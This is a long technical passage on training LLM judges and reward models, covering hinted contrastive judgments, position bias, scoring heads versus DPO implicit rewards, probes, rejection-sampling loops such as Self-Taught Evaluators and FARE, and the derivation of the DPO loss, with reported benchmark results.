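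Human labels had only a small advantage over altered instructions in their experiments. After one round of training, the judge trained on human labels from HelpSteer2 scored 85.6% overall and the one trained on altered instructions scored 83.9%, but after several more rounds the judge trained on altered instructions scored higher. HelpSteer2 was only about half as large as the other dataset, so the human data may have been better per label. Mixing the two sources in various proportions gave scores between 83.3% and 85.8%, so even the best mixture was hardly better than human labels alone.

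### From one label to a pair of judgments

Developers sample several judgments of the same answer pair to get both right and wrong verdicts. Ye and colleagues sample eight judgments from the model they are about to train, treat any without a clear verdict as wrong, and form up to four judgment pairs. Wang, Xu and colleagues instead sample 20 judgments from a teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

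Saha and colleagues have their judge first read only the prompt and write a plan for evaluating answers to it, then apply the plan to the two answers. They sample five plans and apply each one eight times, which makes 40 judgments per answer pair. Both judgments in a training pair follow the same plan, so they differ in how well the judge carried it out.

Sampling produces no judgment pair when every verdict is the same. If a judge has a 90% chance of being right about an answer pair, eight independent samples will all be right 43% of the time (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). With 20 samples, this falls to 12%. Losing an easy answer pair matters little, but pairs that the judge gets wrong 90% of the time are lost equally often, and the judge has the most to learn from those.

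In October 2024 Ye and colleagues introduced a remedy in their judge, Con-J, named for its contrastive judgments. They prompt the model twice more, supplying a verdict each time as a hint. For the prism problem, one prompt states that answer 1 is better than answer 2 and asks for the reasons, and the other states the reverse. The model therefore produces a judgment for each side, whatever it would have concluded by itself. Con-J's training data includes a pair of these hinted judgments for every answer pair, even when ordinary sampling has already produced both verdicts. They remove the hint from the prompt for training, so the judge has to learn to reach the verdict without it.

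The hints made a large difference in two of the three areas that Ye and colleagues tested.

| Con-J version | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Trained without hinted pairs | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Trained with hinted pairs | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

The difference for code was not statistically significant. Leaving out the hints also meant training on fewer judgment pairs and fewer prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether a hinted judgment is as good as one from ordinary sampling.

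There is good reason to suspect that critiques are worse when the model is given the verdict before writing them. The model doesn't have to work out which answer is better, so it can write anything that sounds like support for the verdict. If it is told that answer 1 is better, it might praise the clear explanation of the formula and never check the division. Because the verdict is right, this critique becomes a preferred example, which trains the judge to skip checking the arithmetic.

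Ye and colleagues found critiques of this kind in the trained judge, Con-J. In one problem, soldiers lay 350 meters of line a day for three days and must reach 2,000 meters by laying equal amounts on each of the last two days. Con-J had to choose between a wrong answer, 700, and the correct one, 475. It chose 475, but in its critique it called the wrong answer "straightforward and accurate" and compared the two mainly on presentation. As training continued, Con-J's critiques and verdicts both became more accurate but less consistent with each other. Ye and colleagues suspect that this is because the labels cover only verdicts. They didn't test whether the hints contribute.

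A poor critique written with a hint probably does more damage as the preferred example than as the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that better preferred texts consistently improved DPO results, while the quality of the rejected texts made little difference. The paper studied ordinary answers, so the finding may not hold for critiques. If it does, a developer should sample the preferred critique without a hint wherever possible and use a hint only to obtain the rejected one.

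Hinted critiques may sound more one-sided than ordinary ones, because the model had no reason to weigh the alternative. If only the rejected judgments came from hints, the critic could learn to avoid a one-sided tone instead of a wrong verdict. Con-J's hinted pairs avoid this because both judgments in each pair come from hints.

### Three types of pair

Con-J and EvalPlanner train on pairs of complete judgments. Wang, Xu and colleagues added two other types of pair and used 680,000 pairs in all to train judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters.

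| Type | Input | Preferred output | Rejected output | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and verdict | Prompt and answers | Judgment with the right verdict | Judgment with the wrong verdict | 70% |
| Verdict only | Prompt and answers, with no request for a critique | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | 15% |
| Response deduction | Prompt and a correct judgment | The original answers | Answers that a weaker model guessed from the judgment | 15% |

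Pairs with a critique and a verdict are meant to teach the judge to reason well, but only a few words of a long judgment state the verdict. DPO compares the probabilities of whole judgments, so the model can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected judgments largely by changing how likely it is to use certain phrases in the critique. In a verdict-only pair, the outputs may differ by a single letter, so the model is trained entirely on the choice between the answers. Developers can easily make these pairs by deleting the critiques from existing pairs and changing the instructions.

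Response deduction reverses the judge's usual task by training it to reconstruct answers from the correct judgment of them. This is meant to teach the judge what good and bad answers look like. The rejected answers come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the judge could learn to recognize that model's style, a cue similar to those that affect synthetic answer pairs.

Wang, Xu and colleagues trained versions of their 8-billion-parameter judge, each leaving out one of the added types. Leaving out the verdict-only pairs lowered average accuracy on seven tests of comparing two answers from 80.9% to 76.3%, even though the judge still wrote critiques when tested. Leaving out response deduction lowered it only to 80.3% and slightly improved the judge's ratings of single answers. The evidence for verdict-only pairs is much stronger, since a 0.6-point difference could easily come from random variation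 between training runs.

### Both orders of every answer pair

If the better answer always came first in the training data, a judge could get every verdict right by choosing answer 1. Shuffling the order prevents this, but keeping only the correct judgments can bring the imbalance back. A judge that favors the first answer will be right more often when the better answer comes first, so more of its correct judgments will be for answer 1. Fine-tuning on those judgments would strengthen the bias. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues avoid this by keeping equal numbers of correct judgments for answer 1 and answer 2.

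A developer needs to sample judgments with each pair of solutions in both orders to find out whether the judge has solved the problem. Suppose a judge chooses whichever solution to the prism problem comes first. Its judgments are all right when the correct solution is first, which makes the pair look easy, but all wrong when the order is swapped. Saha and colleagues therefore apply each plan four times in each order. They never pair judgments across orders, because both judgments in a pair must respond to the same input, and "answer 1 is better" is right in one order and wrong in the other.

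Whitehouse and colleagues tested how much this helps by training one 8-billion-parameter judge on a random order of each pair and another on both orders. On JudgeBench, verdict flips fell from 32.9% to 27.7% of pairs and position-consistent accuracy rose from 36.6% to 42.0%, but JudgeBench is small, so the improvement may be partly due to chance. On the much larger PPE Correctness, flips barely changed, at 36.7% and 36.8%, and position-consistent accuracy rose by less than a point. Having both orders in the data seems to do little by itself to remove position bias, but it allows training to use a reward that depends on the judge being right in both. J1 does this by putting the two orders in the same batch, which reduced flips on PPE Correctness to 28.7%.

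### One answer pair as two training examples

The prism problem can become a training example for either DPO or reinforcement learning on verdicts. The judgments below are illustrative.

| | DPO | Reinforcement learning on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Judging instructions, the question and both answers | The same |
| Preferred judgment | "96 divided by 16 is 6. Answer 1 gets this right. Answer 2 sets up the same division but gets 5. Answer 1 is better." | None |
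| Rejected judgment | "Both answers use the right formula, but answer 2 is more concise. Answer 2 is better." | None |
| Label | Used beforehand to sort the judgments | Stored with the input: answer 1 |

For DPO, the developer needs both the preferred and the rejected judgment before training on the example. The version with the answers swapped needs its own two judgments, because the solution that gets 6 is now answer 2. At 40 judgments per answer pair, the 21,729 pairs that Saha and colleagues used require about 870,000 judgments.

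Reinforcement learning needs only the label. The judge still has to write many judgments, but it writes them during training. For example, the current version of the judge might write four judgments of the prism problem, three correctly choosing answer 1 and one choosing answer 2. The verdict reward gives each correct judgment 1 and the wrong one 0, for an average of 0.75. In GRPO, before any rescaling, each correct judgment is 0.25 above the average and becomes more likely, while the wrong one is 0.75 below it and becomes less likely. To swap the order, the developer exchanges the answers and changes the label to "answer 2".

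One advantage of stored judgments is that the developer can read them before training begins. If a preferred critique praises the layout of answer 1 and never mentions the division, the developer can remove it. In reinforcement learning on verdicts, the same critique would earn the full reward every time the judge wrote it.

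## Critics that return only a score

The labeled answer pairs described above can also train a critic that returns only a score. This is the ordinary reward model, the simplest critic trained on preferences. It learns from the answers and their labels alone, so training it doesn't require sampling or sorting written judgments.

### The scoring head

A language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and the last layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next word. To make a reward model, a developer replaces that last layer with a scoring head, which is a single list of weights u. The model reads the prompt x and the answer y, and its score is the weighted sum of the hidden state h at the end of the answer:

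r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss over pairs of a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training usually adjusts the whole model along with the head, and it takes fairly little compute. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) needed about 36 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model on roughly 100,000 examples.

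Such a critic gives no reasons for its scores. If it scores the two answers to the prism problem 1.3 and 0.4, a reader can't tell whether it detected the faulty division or just favored the layout of the better answer. It also can't reason longer about a hard case, because it reads each answer once, whether the answer is one line of arithmetic or a page of proof. A critic that writes text can work through the division before reaching a verdict.

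A critic that returns only a score is fast, which suits reinforcement learning, where a model may write many answers to one prompt. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 runs of the critic, whereas comparing every pair takes 120.

### Reading a score from a model trained with DPO

DPO can produce scores without a scoring head. In this use, the preferred and rejected texts are answers, not judgments, and the model learns to write better answers. With π for the trained model and π_ref for the reference model, the implicit reward of an answer is:

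r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

DPO's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss above with this quantity in place of the head's score. To rank two answers, a developer runs each through both models, adds up the log probabilities of its words under each model, and subtracts one total from the other. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability under the trained model | −42 | −30 |
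| Log probability under the reference model | −45 | −29 |
| Difference | 3 | −1 |
| Implicit reward with β = 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Answer 1 ranks higher, even though the trained model is much less likely to write it than answer 2, because training raised the probability of answer 1 and lowered that of answer 2. The scores differ by 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance that people would prefer answer 1. Computing the scores with a different β changes that percentage but not the ranking.

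Anyone who has trained a model with DPO therefore has a critic without training one separately, and can use it to label the model's new answers for another round of training. This critic may not be a good one, though. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with learning an explicit reward.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin and colleagues tested this on three open models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on three preference datasets, once with a scoring head and once with DPO, and tested both versions on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the two methods were nearly equal, with an average accuracy of 76.6% for the scoring head and 76.7% for DPO's implicit reward. On the other datasets, the scoring head averaged 66.3% and the implicit reward 63.5%, and the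 scoring head was ahead for all nine combinations of model and training dataset.

Both methods scored at least ten points lower when the dataset changed, so the change mattered far more than the choice of method. The method that did better on familiar data could also do worse on other data. When the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model learned from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, the implicit reward scored 3.6 points higher than the other method on held-out pairs but 2 points lower on other data.

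The difference between the two critics carried over to training. Lin and colleagues had a 2-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each prompt, used either the scoring head or the implicit reward to pick the best and worst, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. After two rounds, the model's answers beat GPT-4's 13.9% of the time with the scoring head and 11.1% with the implicit reward, compared with 10.1% before the first round. The experiment covered only one small model, but the scoring head also did better in the accuracy results.

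Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, distinguished unfamiliar wording from unfamiliar subject matter. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
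|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scoring head generalized much better to new wording than the implicit reward did. In the fifth row, the most striking case, the implicit reward reached almost perfect accuracy on mathematics after training but did little better than chance on mathematics written in another style.

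The evidence conflicts on whether a scoring head or the implicit reward carries over better to new subjects, so a developer can't assume that either will. The implicit reward was ten points better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues found mixed results on RewardBench's reasoning section, which also consists of mathematics and code. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% with a scoring head and 71.7% with the implicit reward, but when they trained the same model on votes from Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward was ahead by 73.6% to 62.0%. The last row of the table doesn't favor either method, since both scored at about chance level.

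### Why wording matters so much

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to what each method adjusts. Suppose for simplicity that training changes only the last layer and leaves the hidden states alone. One training step on a pair then changes a scoring head's score for some other answer in proportion to

h(other answer) · (h(better answer) − h(worse answer))

Another answer's score rises if its hidden state is more similar to the better answer's than to the worse answer's. Hidden states largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer rises in score along with the original.

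With the implicit reward, a similar product of hidden states appears for every pair of words in the two answers, but each product has a coefficient that depends on the words. The coefficient is positive when the words match and often negative when they differ but could replace each other, because such words compete for the same probability. If the better answer begins "The height is 6", training makes "The" more likely as the first word and therefore "It" less likely, which counts against "It is 6 decimeters high". Lowering the probability of a bad answer can likewise raise the reward of its paraphrases.

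Razin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four fixed wordings of each. The scoring head and the implicit reward both ranked those wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the scoring head was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so training had given the implicit reward the wrong preference for the new wordings.

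Razin and colleagues proved that a model need not learn to write good answers for its implicit reward to recognize them. This contradicts an older explanation, that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must learn to do both. For a model to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a given margin, its chance of writing a correct answer need grow by no more than a factor of e^(margin/β). With a margin of 0.4 and β of 0.1, that factor is about 55, so a model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer could learn to rank perfectly and still have only about a 55-in-a-billion chance of writing one.

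They confirmed this with a puzzle whose correct answers are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the scoring head, yet the same model never produced a correct route. The gap between the implicit reward and scoring heads remained when they removed the reference model from the formula, and also when they trained scoring heads on the hidden states of every word instead of just the last.

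### Likelihood and length

Some developers leave out the reference model and score an answer by its log probability under the trained model alone. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* for a critic that scores answers to legal questions. The critic has to prefer answers supported by the retrieved passages, and prefer a refusal when the passages don't contain the evidence.

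Every additional word lowers an answer's total log probability, so this kind of score favors short answers. In the legal data, refusals averaged about 11 tokens (words or parts of words) and the answers paired with them about 100. A critic that chose the shorter text would pick the refusal whether or not it was the correct choice. On their legal test, Franzone and colleagues therefore divided the log probability by the number of tokens. With this average, however, a long answer full of predictable phrases can outscore a short, precise one.

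They also rewrote the refusals and other answers in the training pairs to similar lengths, keeping the original faults. Ministral-8B, an open model, scored 59.3% before training and 61.9% after DPO on the original legal pairs. With the rewritten pairs it reached 81.8%, and adding pairs on general topics brought it to 84.9%. Some of this gain may come from learning the rewriting style, because they describe the test pairs as rewritten too. Even so, differences in length in the original pairs evidently kept the critic from learning much of what it was supposed to learn.

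The model needed to learn from the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones. When Franzone and colleagues fine-tuned the same model only to imitate the preferred answers in the same data, its accuracy on the legal test rose by 1.9 points, compared with 35.3 points for DPO. Imitating a good answer can also make a similar bad answer more probable, and the ranking depends on the difference between the two.

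A score computed without the reference model also reflects any preferences the model had before training. On yes-or-no questions about American housing law, the untrained Ministral-8B chose "Yes" almost every time, so it got 100% of the questions whose answer was "Yes" right and 0.3% of those whose answer was "No". DPO raised the average of the two figures from 50.2% to 67.4%. Subtracting the reference model's log probability would directly cancel a fixed preference for one word.

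### Scores and written verdicts

A model's hidden state can contain a better judgment than the one it writes. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave judge models a question, an answer and one criterion, such as whether the answer explains where a star's energy comes from. They obtained each model's decisions in three ways: by having it write "Yes" or "No", by comparing its probabilities for the two words, and by adding a probe. They trained the probe, a small scoring head, on GPT-4o's decisions about individual criteria rather than on answer pairs, and kept the model's other weights fixed.

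With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on science questions, the written verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.443, the word probabilities 0.449 and the probe 0.835. Macro-F1 balances performance on criteria the answer meets and criteria it fails. The written verdicts were mostly too lenient. For example, one verdict credited an answer with explaining that mass becomes energy, although the answer mentioned only that stars turn hydrogen into helium by fusion. The probe correctly judged that criterion unmet.

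Much of this advantage came from training, which the model that wrote its verdicts had not received. Fine-tuning that model on GPT-4o's decisions raised its score to 0.708. On a second dataset with a more uniform format, the fine-tuned model got 90.2% of the weighted decisions right, compared with 87.5% for the probe on the original model. The probe's main strength may be that it needs little data. It scored 0.805 on the science questions after training on only 100 of them.

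Xie and colleagues then used several judges as rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO. GPT-4o graded the resulting models on 100 held-out questions.

| Judge used as the reward | Final score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe used 2.33 hours of judging time, while the 8B judge that wrote its verdicts used 24.98. Using the probe reduced total training time by much less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because judging ran in parallel and was only part of the work.

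The result shows that a small trained judge can replace a larger untrained one at about a tenth of the judging cost, but the gain in quality is less clear. The 95% intervals for the two final scores, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662, overlap heavily, and each score comes from a single training run. GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and the final grades, which favors the probe because it was trained to imitate GPT-4o.

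The largest probe was the most accurate on stored answers but produced the weakest trained model. In a sample of eight groups of answers, it gave nearly the same high score to every answer in a group, which leaves GRPO with almost nothing to learn from. This likely explains the weak result, but eight groups are too few to be sure.

### Writing a critique before the score

The 8B judge in that experiment gave only a "Yes" or "No", so the comparison doesn't show whether writing a critique first would have helped. A hybrid critic, such as Critique-out-Loud, writes a critique of the answer, and a scoring head then takes the prompt, answer and critique as input. The critic learns to write critiques through supervised fine-tuning and to score answers through the Bradley-Terry loss.

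For the prism problem, the critique could work out that 96 divided by 16 is 6, so the head would not have to detect the error from one reading of the answer. The developer can also sample several critiques and average the scores. But generating critiques word by word gives up much of the speed that makes score-only critics attractive.

The critique also may not explain the score. The scoring head takes the answer as input too, so it can learn to reward a confident tone or a tidy layout regardless of the critique. A developer can test for this by replacing the critique with one that describes a serious error and checking whether the score falls.

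## Fine-tuning a critic on its own correct judgments

A critic that writes out its judgments can produce its own training examples. The developer has it judge labeled inputs, discards every judgment with the wrong verdict, and uses the rest for supervised fine-tuning. This produces a better critic, which writes the judgments for the next round. Researchers call the filtering step rejection sampling. If the critic writes four judgments of the prism problem and three choose answer 1, the correct verdict, any of those three can become a training example.

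*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method that trained models on their own reasoning when it led to the right result.

The method is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning samples judgments from the current critic and changes the critic's weights by the average of

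reward × ∇ log π(judgment | input)

Here π is the probability that the critic gives to a judgment, and ∇ is the change in weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The verdict reward is 0 for a wrong judgment, so those terms vanish and the critic learns only to imitate correct judgments. However, reinforcement learning normally adds a baseline, which makes wrong judgments less likely. It also samples new judgments every few updates, whereas rejection sampling may make hundreds of updates before sampling again.

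### Self-Taught Evaluators

In August 2024 Wang, Kulikov and colleagues used this method to train a judge from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with labels from their altered-instruction pairs. In each round they sampled 15 judgments of every answer pair, kept one correct judgment at random and dropped pairs that had none. They then fine-tuned the original Llama model instead of the latest judge, so each judge affected the next only through its judgments. They expected the training set to grow each round because a better judge gets more pairs right. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports such growth for an 11-billion-parameter judge of images and text.

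Over five rounds, the Llama judge's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9%, 86.0%, 87.5%, 87.7% and finally 88.3%. About two-thirds of the gain came in the first round, when the judgments came from Mixtral, a different model. The remaining 4.4 points came from the judge's own judgments.

The gains were also uneven. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% on hard chat prompts but only from 78.5% to 81.0% on reasoning, even though all the training prompts were classed as reasoning. On the HelpSteer2 validation set, position-consistent accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. Agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, barely rose, from 77.8% to 78.9%.

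### FARE's data and training

Xu and colleagues applied the method on a much larger scale in October 2025. Their 2.5 million examples cover five tasks: comparing two answers, finding the wrong step in a solution, checking an answer against a reference answer, checking an answer without one, and rating an answer from 1 to 5. About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets. They made the rest by inserting errors into correct tool calls, or by having 12 models answer questions with known results and grading the answers.

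Each round of training went as follows:

1. They took a batch of unused inputs, 50,000 for FARE-8B or 250,000 for FARE-20B, with the same mix of tasks as the whole dataset.
2. The current judge wrote four judgments of each input at a temperature of 0.9, a setting that makes the samples vary.
3. They compared the verdicts with the label, kept one correct judgment at random and discarded any input that had none.
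4. They removed the critique from 40% of the kept judgments for FARE-8B and 60% for FARE-20B, and changed the instructions to ask for a verdict alone.
5. They sorted the examples by how many of the four judgments had been correct, easiest first, and fine-tuned the current judge on them in that order.

The next round continued from the resulting checkpoint. At these batch sizes, the full dataset took 50 rounds for FARE-8B and 10 for FARE-20B, and each judge generated about 10 million judgments. Xu and colleagues chose the larger batches for FARE-20B to save time, which meant training it on judgments from an older version of itself.

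They objected to using a teacher model because the judge would train on judgments unlike those it would write itself, and because results depend heavily on which teacher the developer picks. They rejected reinforcement learning because it is expensive and brittle, which has limited most judges trained that way to small datasets and a single task.

Experiments by Mahan and colleagues partly support the objection to teachers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference labels from UltraFeedback and tested it on held-out pairs, taking the majority verdict of 32 judgments. The untrained model scored 67.8%. One round of training on GPT-4's correct judgments lowered the score to 62.9%, but two more rounds on the model's own judgments raised it to 71.7%. When the model trained on its own judgments in all three rounds, it scored 67.4%. A teacher's judgments may therefore be useful in the first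 round even if using them in every round works poorly.

FARE-8B's first training step also used a teacher model. Members of the Qwen organization had said publicly that the finished Qwen3 models are hard to fine-tune further, so Xu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, the version without instruction training. They first fine-tuned it on correct judgments from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and called the result Qwen3-8B-ColdStart. *Libra* (2025) relies more heavily on a teacher, using DeepSeek-R1's correct judgments to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

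### Results beside the starting models

Comparing FARE-8B with the ColdStart model shows what the training loop added. The finished Qwen3-8B, tested here without extended reasoning, is what a developer could have used without training a judge. ReasoningJudgeBench also has the judge compare pairs of answers in both orders, and the ProcessBench column is an average over that benchmark's four problem sets.

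| Model | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | PPE Correctness | When2Call | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-ColdStart (start of FARE-8B) | 48.3 | 40.6 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 38.3 |
| FARE-8B | 55.7 | 51.1 | 63.8 | 80.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.3 | 43.6 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 56.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B (start of FARE-20B) | 59.4 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 61.3 | 73.9 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 57.1 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

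Both judges improved on their starting models on every test in the table. FARE-20B's 4.9-point lead on JudgeBench is only 17 pairs and could be chance, but its 2.7-point lead on the much larger PPE Correctness is better evidence. FARE-8B scored slightly lower than the post-trained Qwen3-8B on PPE Correctness, so some of its training only made up for starting from a weaker model.

The largest gains came in finding wrong steps and in judging tool use. The training data included preference pairs published with When2Call, one of the tests. Xu and colleagues removed training examples whose wording overlapped with the tests, but the judges had still trained on tasks similar to those in When2Call.

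The judges also became less sensitive to the order of the answers. FARE-8B gave the same verdict in both orders on 82.3% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for the ColdStart model. For FARE-20B, the figure rose from 77.8% to 82.9%. The training did not directly reward consistency, and Xu and colleagues attribute the change to the amount of data.

In the comparison with gpt-oss-20B, Xu and colleagues ran that model at its low reasoning setting because they had trained FARE-20B from the same setting and wanted fast judges. The results therefore don't show whether FARE-20B would still be ahead with longer reasoning.

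The gap was much wider when the judges chose among ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each MATH problem. The model's ordinary answers were right 24.7% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 53.5%. With written critiques, gpt-oss-20B reached 29.8% and FARE-20B reached 49.9%. However, FARE's training data included answers to MATH problems, and on BigCodeBench, a programming test, FARE-20B led by only 41.2% to 39.3%.

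FARE-8B scored 55.7% on JudgeBench and J1-Llama-8B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 42.0%, but these scores don't show which training method is better because the two started from different models. J1 started from an older model that scored 32.3%, while the ColdStart model already scored above 42.0% before the training loop began. J1 gained more over its start than FARE-8B did (9.7 points against 7.4), but a weaker model also has more room to improve. The training data differed too. J1 trained on about 22,000 answer pairs, while FARE had 2.5 million examples, a third of them answer pairs. To compare the algorithms, a developer would have to run both from the same starting model on the same data, which Xu and colleagues did not do.

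### What the filter discards

With this method, the critic learns nothing from its wrong judgments. Mahan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the model's own correct judgments left its accuracy on UltraFeedback at 67.4%, no better than before training. When they also used the wrong judgments, as the rejected halves of DPO pairs, accuracy rose to 73.9%. Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts alone, without critiques, also reached about 73 to 74%, so the labels clearly contained information the model could learn from.

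Both Wang, Kulikov and colleagues and Xu and colleagues improved their critics by training on correct judgments alone, so the method can work. Model size can't fully explain the difference in results, since FARE-8B is as small as Mahan and colleagues' judge. Some of FARE's gain may come from the examples without critiques, which resemble the verdict-only training that worked for Mahan and colleagues. Xu and colleagues varied the share of these examples between 30% and 70% and found little effect on accuracy with answer pairs, but they didn't try leaving them out. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) also puts extra weight on the verdict, combining rejection sampling of critiques with a reinforcement learning loss on the verdict.

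The filter also removes the inputs that are hardest for the critic. If each of K independent samples is right with probability p, at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Chance that one judgment is right | Input survives with 4 samples | Input survives with 15 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 26% |
| 10% | 34% | 79% |
| 25% | 68% | 99% |
| 50% | 94% | Almost 100% |

FARE samples four judgments per input, so it discards about two-thirds of the inputs that its judge gets right a tenth of the time. It also uses each input in only one round, so it never retries a discarded input. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues judged their data again in every round, so a hard pair that wasidentified wrongly at first could still be judged correctly once the judge had improved.

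More samples help, and a developer can save computation by taking them only where the first attempt failed. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) describes this approach for a model that must give a verdict and quote evidence from a source text. Two models made one attempt each and produced a right verdict for 86.2% of the training inputs. They then took up to 32 and 8 further samples respectively, each on the inputs it had got wrong, which raised the share to 96.5% and left 253 inputs without a usable example. Sampling still took most of the computation, at 6.8 GPU-hours compared with 2.9 for fine-tuning.

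STaR's remedy was to give the model the right answer as a hint, as Con-J does. Mahan and colleagues tried a version of this, fine-tuning their judge on critiques from a model that knew the correct verdict. The judge matched the DPO version on held-out UltraFeedback pairs but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. They suspect that what the judge learned didn't carry over to new tasks because the critiques were too unlike its own writing.

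A simpler option would be to keep the discarded inputs as verdict-only examples, since their labels are known. Xu and colleagues make their verdict-only examples from judgments that passed the filter, so these examples include none of the hard inputs that were discarded.

### What the filter lets through

The filter keeps lucky guesses along with well-founded verdicts. Suppose a judge evaluates a difficult answer pair many times, finds the real mistake 20% of the time, and guesses the other 80%, getting half of those guesses right. Then 60% of its judgments have the right verdict, but two-thirds of those are lucky guesses, so a correct judgment chosen at random will usually contain a critique that missed the mistake.

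Lucky verdicts are rarer when there are more options. If the judge has to name the first wrong step out of ten, a guess is right only a tenth of the time. The same judge would then be right 28% of the time, and less than a third of its correct judgments would be lucky. Filtering would remove more of the hard inputs, but the remaining critiques would be more trustworthy.

This difference may help explain one of FARE's ablations. Training on the easiest examples first, instead of in random order, raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's ProcessBench score from 53.4 to 58.0 but barely changed its average on answer pairs, from 61.5 to 61.1. This order ends with examples on which only one judgment in four was right. For answer pairs, many of those right judgments probably reflect lucky guesses or wrong labels, whereas a correctly located error is more likely to come with a sound critique. Xu and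 colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Their ablations also did not test the effect of lucky verdicts, learning from wrong judgments or recovering the discarded inputs. They did test the finished judges without critiques. When FARE-8B gave only a verdict, its score on JudgeBench rose from 55.7% to 60.0%, and its average over five tests of answer pairs rose from 66.0% to 69.2%. Its critiques evidently did not help it choose between answers. Training on unsound critiques could produce this result, but so could a small model making ordinary mistakes as it writes a critique and then relying on them for its verdict.

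FARE-20B needed to reason in writing for at least some tasks. Without its written reasoning and the critique that follows, its score fell from 84.4 to 73.3 on ProcessBench and from 74.4% to 68.9% on PPE Correctness, but rose from 76.7% to 89.1% on When2Call.

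## Training a critic directly on preferred and rejected judgments

Fine-tuning on correct judgments throws the wrong ones away. DPO uses them as the rejected halves of judgment pairs.

### From the reward objective to the loss

DPO starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The input x contains the prompt and the answers to be judged, and r(x, j) is the unknown reward that a judgment j deserves. The aim is a critic π whose judgments have the highest possible average of

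r(x, j) − β × log(π(j | x) / π_ref(j | x))

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(j | x) = π_ref(j | x) × e^(r(x, j)/β) / Z(x)

Each judgment's probability under the best critic is its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over every judgment the model could write, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute that sum in practice. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by first solving the equation for the reward:

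r(x, j) = β × log(π*(j | x) / π_ref(j | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both judgments in a pair respond to the same input, so the term with Z(x) cancels. For a preferred judgment j⁺ and a rejected judgment j⁻, this leaves

margin = β × [log(π(j⁺ | x) / π_ref(j⁺ | x)) − log(π(j⁻ | x) / π_ref(j⁻ | x))]

loss = −log σ(margin)

Each training step pushes the log probability of the preferred judgment up and that of the rejected one down, both with a strength of β × σ(−margin). The push is strongest for pairs that the critic still ranks wrongly and fades as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting can make the model's output degenerate.

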